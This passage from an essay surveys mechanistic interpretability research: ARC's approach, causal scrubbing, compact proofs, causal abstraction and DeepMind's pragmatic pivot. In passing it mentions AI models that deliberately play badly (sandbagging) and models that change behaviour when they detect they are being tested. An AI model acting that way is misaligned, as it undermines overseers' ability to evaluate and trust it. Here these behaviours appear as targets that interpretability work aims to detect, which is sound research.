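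Gao's stated goal is closest to explaining every component. He considers it a shortcoming of his team's work that neurons picked at random from a whole model are much harder to understand than those in the circuits the team isolates. This would hardly matter to someone who only wanted to explain certain behaviours. However, his measure for circuits tests one behaviour at a time.

In 2021, Christiano aimed to account for a network's behaviour. He expected many neurons to be so complicated and messy that a person could understand only one small aspect of each at a time. He thought researchers could still write algorithms that they fully understood and that performed as well as the network. Such an algorithm wouldn't need to contain anything that corresponds to a given neuron.

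ARC now hopes to use the structure of a model to estimate any quantity of interest. Christiano thinks this requires an "exhaustive fine-grained understanding" that captures everything the model has learned, except for unstructured detail. He thinks there is an exponential amount of such detail, and ARC would capture more of it as it used more computing power.

On this approach, a computer rather than a person would have the understanding. Asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano said it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. The explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess or use the word "trying". If the program sometimes deliberately played badly, the explanation would give it a lower chance of winning those games. For a more dangerous system, an explanation might similarly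 show a sudden jump in the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Whether anyone could hold all the detail

In the longest objection under Gao's essay, the commenter thinks full understanding of an AI is unattainable if it means that some person can answer arbitrary questions about the AI without handing them to another system. Reality is very detailed, an AI inherits much of that detail, and the commenter thinks no one can hold it all in their head.

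The commenter argues that looking up the relevant detail for each question isn't enough. To be certain of an answer, the person must also show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the AI would make it false, and that takes knowledge of the rest of the AI. A defender could give up certainty and ask only for answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter is less hopeful about this than before, because networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model is producing. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call the project ambitious once it gives up certainty.

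The commenter nevertheless likes most of the research done under that name and thinks it more likely than other work to apply to future systems. The dispute is mostly about whether to describe a probably impossible goal as the aim. Someone else argued for judging these projects by where they could lead after ten years with a lot of AI labour. Another commenter proposed fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two-layer models. A mathematician asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. Such local explanations would satisfy someone who wanted every behaviour covered, provided the regions included every input that matters.

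ARC answers the objection by no longer requiring that a human read the explanation. This removes the problem of memory, but people then have to trust an explanation they can't follow. They need a mechanical test to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and researchers have proposed several.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by changing everything that, if the explanation is right, should make no difference. The post illustrates it with a small network that receives three numbers. Suppose researchers believe that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D finds out whether at least one of them is. They also believe that part C and the third number don't matter. The test then goes roughly as follows:

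1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7). If the researchers are right, D's value on it is "true".
2. Pick another input on which D should be "true", such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A should be "true" and B "false".
3. For A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 6). Only the 9 and the 3 matter according to the hypothesis, so the other numbers that feed into A and B come from random inputs.
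4. Take C's activation from a random input as well.
5. Compute the output from all these borrowed values, and score it against the correct answer for the original input, (5, 6, 7). Repeat this many times and average the scores.

By the end, the network may have received no numbers from the original input. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform as well as before.

The borrowed activations are always ones that the component produces, which avoids some of the problems with setting a component to zero or to its average. Borrowing also better fits the claim that a component doesn't matter, which usually means that the task doesn't depend on the component's information about this particular input. Borrowing from a random input removes exactly that information.

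Redwood tried the test on a small model that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The researchers thought that two attention heads checked whether the sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and began with an opening one, while a third head checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. They scored versions of this explanation on a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Versions that described only some of the heads in detail scored 88% and 84%, and the version that described all of them in detail scored 72%.

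The researchers also tested a popular explanation of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The simple explanation kept only 35% of performance. When they let information travel along several more paths, the figure rose to 86%, so the mechanism was real but considerably more complicated than it is usually described.

A perfect score would not prove that an explanation is complete. If someone claims that the spare neuron in the absolute-value network doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces its activation with one from a random input. Both activations are zero, so the claim gets a perfect score. Causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation covers a behaviour on a given set of inputs, so it can miss components that matter only in other conditions. Redwood also notes that the test can't distinguish between two features that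 always occur together in the data, and that it may pass an explanation that omits parts which work against the main mechanism. The researchers suggested having an adversary look for omitted details that would change the score.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three tests of this general kind. Even so, few explanations do well on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits Gao's team found in networks trained to have few connections are "not fully faithful" by its standards. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation when the explanation is complicated. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) explains that the number of paths through a network grows exponentially and each path needs its own partial run.

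Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability within months. He thinks the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter reported that existing explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up quite well. Gao and Shlegeris largely agree about the scores, but Gao sees in them a measure worth improving on, while Shlegeris takes them as evidence that the field won't improve enough.

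### Replacing a part with a hand-built version

A more direct test is to replace part of a network with something people wrote themselves. If the network works as well as before, they have probably understood what the part did. Christiano thought in 2021 that a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than anything else people knew about neural networks.

Christiano's best example was the handwritten replacement for an image-recognition network's curve detectors. He reports that setting the original detectors to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and that the replacement recovered half of the loss. He was cautious about this result because the sample was small and because removing a part entirely can do so much damage that even a crude imitation would recover half of the lost accuracy. He wanted replacements that worked at least as well as the original, and suggested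 that researchers could write any efficient function instead of copying the network's architecture. He also suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest cases, and that a single neuron chosen at random might be much harder.

Replacing a whole network with a written program is weaker evidence of understanding than replacing one part of it. People have written programs that play chess very well without explaining how any trained network plays it. Replacing one part is more informative because the rest of the network depends on details of that part's output.

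### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can guarantee something about inputs nobody has tried, and a better explanation of the network gives a tighter guarantee. Suppose you want to prove that the absolute-value network never outputs more than 4 when x is between −4 and 4. If you know only that each of its two neurons outputs between 0 and 4, you have to allow for both reaching 4 together, so you can prove only that the network's output is at most 8. If you also know that only one neuron is ever active at a time, you can prove that it is at most 4.

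*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network used for language models), each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

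The models attend to all four numbers, give larger ones more attention, and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In a list with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined.

For each model, the researchers computed a number from the weights that provably can't exceed the model's true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic this took. Wherever a proof didn't explain part of the model, it had to assume that this part did whatever would hurt accuracy most. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

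| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its main paths and check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique that exploits how little some quantities vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

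Running the model on all 16.8 million lists gives a perfect guarantee and requires no understanding. Knowing how the model divides into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest useful proofs need the whole explanation, but they can guarantee only about 70%, because the explanation isn't quite accurate. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models whose attention was closer to the simple rule.

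A proof has to account for small effects that an ablation can miss. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary experiment would suggest that part is irrelevant. A proof has to rule out the possibility that many such effects add up on some list. The worst-case error can grow quickly. If each layer of a network could at worst double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024, even if errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem within a single layer. When they simplified several of its matrices separately, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

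Later work has extended the method without solving this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic) gave a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length. According to the paper, the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models is that each proof must be written by hand. It outlines how to construct proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, this gave meaningful guarantees within individual layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total strength at a neuron, although changing the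 crosscoder's training could double this share with almost no downside.

Other researchers have tried to guarantee that an explanation holds for all inputs close to a given one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for findings about attention. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simpler networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers interpret in place of the model. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of the 20 most active features in the worst-affected layer. They also computed an upper limit on how far the simpler network could depart from the model, and found that the gap was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one simpler network cut the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features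 that a change of wording wouldn't displace them. Some of this instability comes from the model, whose prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. Their method checks one layer at a time because it doesn't yet scale to a whole language model.

### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, accepts explanations without a guarantee. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, an explanation is an estimate of a network's performance derived from its weights rather than from running it on examples. In practice, ARC tests whether this estimate is as accurate as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing power. ARC also has a stricter standard for full understanding, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of learning the result of a fair coin flip. The surprise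 in the explanation, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, should total no more than the bits of selection that training used to find the network.

One of the networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one after the other, and has to say which is the second-largest, which here means the smaller. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After the first number, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), just as in the absolute-value network. After the second, they hold

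ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

If the first of these is positive, x₀ is smaller, and if the second is positive, x₁ is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same thing but gets about 1 case in 13,000 wrong, because two quantities that should be equal differ by roughly one part in 2,000. To explain its accuracy, ARC had to check the signs and rough sizes of the parameters (14 bits), make four comparisons (4 bits), and confirm in two regions that the two quantities are nearly equal (22 bits). The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training needed, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

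The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out that one neuron tracks the largest number so far and that others compute the largest number with one input left out. They used this to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. They still don't consider the trained network explained. Most of the trained network's 16 neurons have no known counterpart among the 22 in the hand-built one, and the researchers ignored approximation errors that matter more as the neurons get more complicated. They also can't use what they know to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

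Readers attempted the challenge in the comments, starting with *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One reader fitted a formula to four neurons, and another described how the network's state moves along a spiral as it reads the numbers. The second reader was asked to use this description to estimate the accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. Under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter has since claimed to have computed the accuracy exactly, but the code is private. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC.

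## The view that understanding requires the right level of description

Even ARC's exhaustive explanations would leave out some detail, because there is far too much to include. Many philosophers of science and some interpretability researchers would instead leave detail out because they think an explanation gets better when it drops whatever makes no difference to the thing it explains. On this view, understanding a network depends on finding the right level of description, which can be as fine as single weights or as coarse as whole algorithms or goals.

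### Mechanisms and sketches of mechanisms

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists usually explain something by describing the mechanism that produces it. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from some starting condition to some end. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include transmitter molecules and the receptors on the second cell, and the activities include releasing the molecules and binding them. The organisation matters too, since the same molecules would carry no signal if they were released in the wrong place. Machamer, Darden and Craver also observed that researchers in every field treat some parts as basic and leave it to others to explain them.

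Craver later described mechanistic descriptions as ranging from sketches to ideally complete descriptions. A sketch has gaps, which words such as "activates", "encodes" or "represents" often hide. For example, "This attention head encodes the subject of the sentence" leaves out what the head does. An ideally complete description would include all the relevant entities, activities and organisation. Most explanations in science fall between the two.

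Some philosophers objected because they took this to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that scientists often have to ignore the parts to see how they are organised. A feedback loop, for example, can work the same way whether it is made of genes or transistors, and a long description of the molecules would hide this. In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan replied that their view had never required every detail, and that a complete explanation needs only those relevant to a particular contrast. If a clock is right at midnight and 45 minutes slow at noon, the number of teeth on its wheels helps explain why it is slow instead of right, but the colour of the brass does not.

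Both sides now agree that irrelevant detail adds nothing, but this reply settles less than it seems to because the relevant details are not as easy to identify in a neural network as they are in a clock. People often have to understand a good deal of a network before they can tell which details are relevant.

### How far down an explanation has to go

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this account of mechanisms to neural networks. They think researchers should study a complex network as they would an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions, finding the parts that perform them and testing the result experimentally. They consider inspecting all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one both hopeless and unnecessary, because researchers are looking for patterns that involve many parameters and often recur, and an explanation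 doesn't have to go "all the way down" to be useful.

Kästner and Crook's main example is the circuit for curve detectors that Olah's team found in an image-recognition network. It spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe it. Some neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. The team also used artificial images to test whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects instead, and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. Kästner and Crook think the handwritten replacement for this circuit was a severe enough test to justify confidence in the explanation, though Christiano was more cautious.

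A second example shows that a fairly coarse description can be the useful one. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the image would point to the label, but wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit in CLIP's classification. The researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict similar ones without tracing individual weights.

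Kästner and Crook, however, want an account of how the whole trained system is organised, not just explanations of a few behaviours, because safety depends on what the system does in situations nobody has tested. Their view differs from Gao's mainly in how detailed the account has to be, since they ask for almost as much coverage.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think a good explanation needs several levels at once. They adapt a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in the 1970s, and apply it to how a language model recalls facts:

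| Level | What it describes | Recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system does, and why | Given "France" and "capital", return "Paris" |
| Algorithmic | The steps | Raise the scores of words linked to France and of words linked to capitals, combine the scores, and choose the highest |
| Primitive operations | The building blocks of those steps | Pairs in which a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" adds the information that goes with it |
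| Implementation | The parts of the network that do this | Particular layers of neurons or attention heads |

Suppose "France" adds 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and "Rome". "Paris" then has the highest score, 4, though with either word alone it would have been tied. (The full algorithm also raises the scores of words linked to the combination of the two.) Someone who knew only which layers were involved could not have worked this out.

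Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies stop at that point. The researchers find a component that affects the behaviour and call it a mechanism without working out what it does. In one case, researchers had found layers that carried factual information in a GPT model, but changing those layers turned out to be an unreliable way to change the facts. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers were wrong about what the layers did because they had no step-by-step account of the rest of the model.

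Neuroscientists have made similar mistakes. They have long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but understood what those circuits did only after someone proposed the computational steps. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who says that large projects to map the brain's connections in the finest possible detail have "overpromised and underdelivered". They conclude that researchers should work both from the top down and from the bottom up, using what they know at each level to limit the possibilities at the others. They still see value in an incomplete explanation if researchers treat it as a step towards a fuller one.

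### Whether there is one correct description

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one natural division into parts, which Sharkey and colleagues suggest when they describe one aim of the field as "carving neural networks at their joints". In biology, for example, one researcher can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event when explaining a reflex, while another can explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real than the other. Which level matters most depends on what the researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it serves such goals, and expect to need several divisions.

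Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a single explanation to aim for, the "ur-explanation", which is the idealised account of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. They also require it to be about the model itself and not the software around it, refer to real entities, make predictions that could turn out false, and give an unbroken causal chain from input to output.

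One explanation this rules out is that the absolute-value network compares x with −x and returns the larger. That gives the right output for every input, but for x = 3 the explanation has intermediate values of 3 and −3, while the neurons hold 3 and 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would therefore reject it, and Williams and colleagues could too, since it gets the causes wrong. The two groups disagree about whether one of the descriptions that pass such a test is the real one.

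The two views are closer in practice than they sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. They cite "Dmitry's Koan", which holds that people can interpret a network only at some chosen precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. A guarantee about a critical system may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for steering a model. The demand for an unbroken chain is harder to reconcile with Vilas and colleagues' tolerance for sketches, although an unbroken chain can still have very large links.

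### Causal abstraction

None of this tells a researcher how to check whether a high-level description is true of a particular network. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to do so. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on both give matching results. More exactly, suppose that τ is a map that translates states of the network into states of the simpler model. For every intervention i on the network that has a matching intervention j on the simpler model, it should be the case that

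τ(state of the network after i) = state of the simpler model after j

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then computes S + c. Researchers guess where in the network S might be, and then test the guess with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching:

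1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the place where S is supposed to be. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
3. Work out what the simpler model does under the same change. S is now 9 and c is still 3, so it gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare this with the network's output.

Without the intervention, the network would output 6. If it outputs 12 with the intervention, the prediction was correct. If the place holds only a, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the sum of all three numbers, the output will be 15. This test makes a change that should produce a particular new answer, whereas causal scrubbing mostly makes changes that should not affect performance.

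One correct prediction is weak evidence. In this example the output would also be 12 if the place held b + c, because 1 + 11 = 12, or a + c, because 10 + 2 = 12. Using the activations from (4, 6, 8) instead would separate the three possibilities, because the output would be 13 if the place held a + b, 14 if it held a + c and 15 if it held b + c.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the share of predictions that are correct, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. If each number is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A place that has no effect on the output would still score 6.7%, because two inputs have the same a + b that often by chance. A place that held only a would score 10%. A score of 100% means that, on every pair tested, the network behaved as if it had computed S there.

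Real networks tend to match a simple algorithm only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compared five hypotheses about each layer: that the network had added no numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. The paper uses this task to show the problem with partly faithful abstractions. An average score of 60%, for example, could mean that the network follows the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on others, but it doesn't show which inputs are which. The paper proposes combining several simple models to describe the network more accurately.

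Researchers can also use interchange interventions during training to give a network the causal structure of a chosen model, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

### What a causal abstraction leaves out

The theory also specifies how detail can be left out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes three operations for turning a network into a simpler algorithm. A researcher can remove a variable while keeping its effect on the others, treat a group of variables as one, or treat several values of a variable as the same value, for example by counting every positive activation of a neuron as "on".

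In the version of the absolute-value network that has a spare neuron, whether the simple model predicts the output correctly depends on how researchers group the neurons. The simple model computes P + Q, where P is the part of the answer that comes from positive inputs and Q is the part that comes from negative ones. Suppose researchers match Q with the second neuron alone, run the network on −2, and set that neuron to zero, its value when x = 3. The simple model predicts an output of 0, but the spare neuron takes over and the network still gives 2. If they match Q with both the second neuron and the spare, and replace both activations with their values at x = 3, the network gives 0 as predicted.

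The successful explanation still doesn't describe the spare neuron separately, but the researchers had to include it in a group. It is much safer to leave a part without its own description than to leave it out of the explanation entirely. Anyone who demands complete tracing could reasonably say that finding the groups was most of the work.

### Who chooses the level

Causal abstraction can test a level of description only after somebody has proposed one. Vilas and colleagues say that researchers usually choose the level arbitrarily, often by copying earlier studies. For years, many researchers assumed the neuron was the right unit, until evidence of superposition led them to look at directions in activation space instead.

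Williams and colleagues would choose the level of description to suit the purpose. This works well when people know what they are looking for, as the engineers who share the work on a laptop usually do. It works less well for someone worried that a model has some dangerous behaviour nobody has thought of, because they don't yet know which details are relevant. Vilas and colleagues would choose the level at which the parts of the network best match a plausible list of steps. That is a better reason than habit, though it favours algorithms that people have already imagined.

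Another possible reply is to let an algorithm find the level. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an existing algorithm for discovering causes recovers a high-level causal model that is a valid abstraction of the detailed system. It tests this in simulations where the right answer is known, and also applies the algorithm to a network that does arithmetic. One assumption is that many low-level variables, such as genes or neurons, do similar jobs. Someone still has to decide whether that is true of a given network, so the method moves part of the choice of level into its assumptions.

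The test inputs can also hide a bad choice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, looked for where a Llama model stores the carry in an addition. The results seemed to locate it in the middle layers, but that location probably held the tens digit of the answer, which always changed along with the carry in those tests. If the model is adding 23 + 14 and researchers replace the carry with the one from 28 + 14, the answer should change from 37 to 47. Replacing the tens digit of the answer would also give 47. Taking the activations from 58 + 14 instead would distinguish the two, because replacing the carry would still give 47 but replacing the tens digit would give 77.

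### Maps that make any algorithm fit

A more serious objection concerns the map between the network and the simpler model. The variable S might not be in any single neuron, so researchers often look for it along some combination of directions in activation space. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a common method, distributed alignment search, which keeps the network fixed and learns which directions to replace so that the algorithm's predictions come true as often as possible. The method searches only for linear combinations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

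*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, if every input leaves a different pattern of activations, the map can recover the input from the pattern and do the algorithm's computation itself. When researchers change one of the algorithm's variables, the map can produce new activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

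Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found maps that reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also succeeded with trained models that were too small to do the task.

Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1988 that, under a loose enough mapping, any ordinary physical object carries out every simple program. A common reply was that a real computer must also behave as the program requires in circumstances that don't arise. Interchange interventions create such circumstances, so the result challenges the view that this reply is enough.

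The simplest answer is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this stops every algorithm from fitting every network. But some evidence suggests that networks store certain things in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Removing the restriction entirely would let every algorithm fit every network again. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

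Linear maps can be misleading too. Suppose one layer holds a, b and c in three neurons, and the next layer adds all three at once. Researchers could treat a + b as one direction and a − b as another. With (1, 2, 3) as the main input, they replace a + b with its value from (4, 6, 8), which is 10, and leave a − b unchanged. The first two neurons now hold 4.5 and 5.5, and the output is 4.5 + 5.5 + 3 = 13, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis would score 100%, even though the network never computes a + b as a separate step. The score correctly shows that the output depends on a and b only through their sum, but observing the network's additions would have shown the same thing.

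Encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on. This suggests that a map's complexity provides information that the score alone does not, and that researchers should count complexity against an explanation.

### Judging explanations by their virtues

Philosophers have long used simplicity, among other things, to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. Interpretability researchers need a similar standard, since two teams have published incompatible explanations of the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability an explanation gives to what researchers observed, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to observations they had not yet made. An explanation is also better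 if it links facts that would otherwise look separate. If two attention heads are each active half the time, treating them as unrelated gives a probability of 1/4 that both are active at once. An explanation in which they are always active together gives 1/2, which is twice as high and so an improvement of one bit.

A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that small changes to it make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

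log(accuracy) − complexity

A special exception is worth adding only if it improves accuracy more than it increases complexity. This requirement has much in common with the gears-level standard. Compact proofs do well on the full list of criteria, but the field as a whole often neglects simplicity and general principles.

Simplicity is hard to define because different measures of it can disagree. One could count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that would generate it. A single enormous lookup table is simpler than five short rules by the first measure, but it takes much longer to write out.

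### Description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose to settle the matter by description length. The cost of describing a network with the help of an explanation has two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

Suppose the network for adding three numbers from 1 to 10 gets 20 of its 1,000 inputs wrong. A table of every output needs about 5 bits for each, or 5,000 bits. "It adds the numbers" might take 50 bits, but each error then needs a correction, with about 10 bits to identify the input and 5 to give the output. The 20 corrections take 300 bits, for a total of 350. If another 60 bits describe a rule that accounts for 18 of the errors, only two corrections remain and the total falls to 140. By this measure, extra detail improves an explanation when it makes the total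 description shorter.

Gauderis and colleagues ask for the least complex explanation that is faithful up to a threshold the user sets, rather than simply minimising the total. Judged on outputs alone, "it adds the numbers" would be chosen at a threshold of 95%, but a threshold of 99% would require the extra rule. They also require an explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each component it describes, within some tolerance, so a correct summary of the outputs would not be enough.

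This partially answers Sutter and colleagues. Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation's length by what it takes to interpret the pieces as well as list them, so an enormously complicated map would make the explanation long. They would also look for a simple way to divide up the network before anyone proposes an algorithm for it, instead of starting with an algorithm and searching for a map that fits. But the user still has to decide how faithful the explanation must be, and on which inputs.

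A short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed file doesn't obviously give anyone more insight than the original. Gauderis and colleagues separate the length of a description from the difficulty of relating its pieces to ideas a person already has, which varies from person to person. They hope that shorter descriptions are usually also easier to relate to familiar ideas, because the regularities a network uses are often ones that people use too. If a code gave shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret, any shortening would count as progress. Nobody has such a code, and the proposal is still theoretical, with no experiments showing that it picks better explanations of real networks.

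Researchers want a short description of a network's computation, but existing methods minimise other things. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find a short description of the activations on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into simple pieces and optimises for a short description of the ones that matter on each input. The paper acknowledges that neither is the same as a short description of the computation, and that its own measures of simplicity may not be the best ones.

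## The view that understanding is enough when it serves the task

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to think it had been minimising the wrong thing. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but at the start of December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped that goal. Gao's essay defending the goal appeared a few days later. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety and tries to understand a model well enough to solve it, which it thinks does not require a complete account of the model.

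### Why the team changed course

Nanda's hopes had been shrinking for some time. After interviewing him in July 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

The team had several reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering was a long way off. Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, so the results of ablations are hard to interpret. Features can be in superposition across several layers as well as within one. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and it isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. Models also do more than they used to. A model may write pages of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random, and use other software, so an explanation of how it picks one word covers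 very little of what it does.

The same progress in AI gave researchers better things to study. Until 2025, hardly anyone had seen a model change its behaviour because it detected that it was being tested. Since then, researchers have been able to examine this in real models instead of speculating about it.

The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the field's successes have come from studying the legible part, and it is willing to ignore the rest or put limits on its effects. Christiano would probably be uneasy about this, since he thought researchers should aim for the least interpretable parts.

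The team admits that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It doesn't want everyone else to stop, but it claims that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on a concrete safety problem.

The argument depends mostly on two of the team's goals. Its main goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, but it would favour short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of smaller steps that researchers can check.

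Gao and Christiano, like the team, want advanced AI to go well. They disagree with the team mainly about whether a series of small, checkable successes will lead to methods that work on dangerous systems.

### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The team hoped that a sparse autoencoder would give it an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much of its other work easier. At first it measured progress by how well an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from only a few features. One way to do this is to run the network on the reconstruction in place of the real activations. Suppose the network's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when researchers delete a layer's activations, and is 2.4 when they use the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered

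(10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95%

of the lost performance. A better design might recover 97% with the same number of features.

The team found designs that scored better, and researchers showed that the method still worked on the largest models. But nobody could say what a better score meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed highly unrealistic, and the team didn't know how much error was acceptable, or what an autoencoder that recovered 97% could do that one that recovered 95% couldn't. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of course, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

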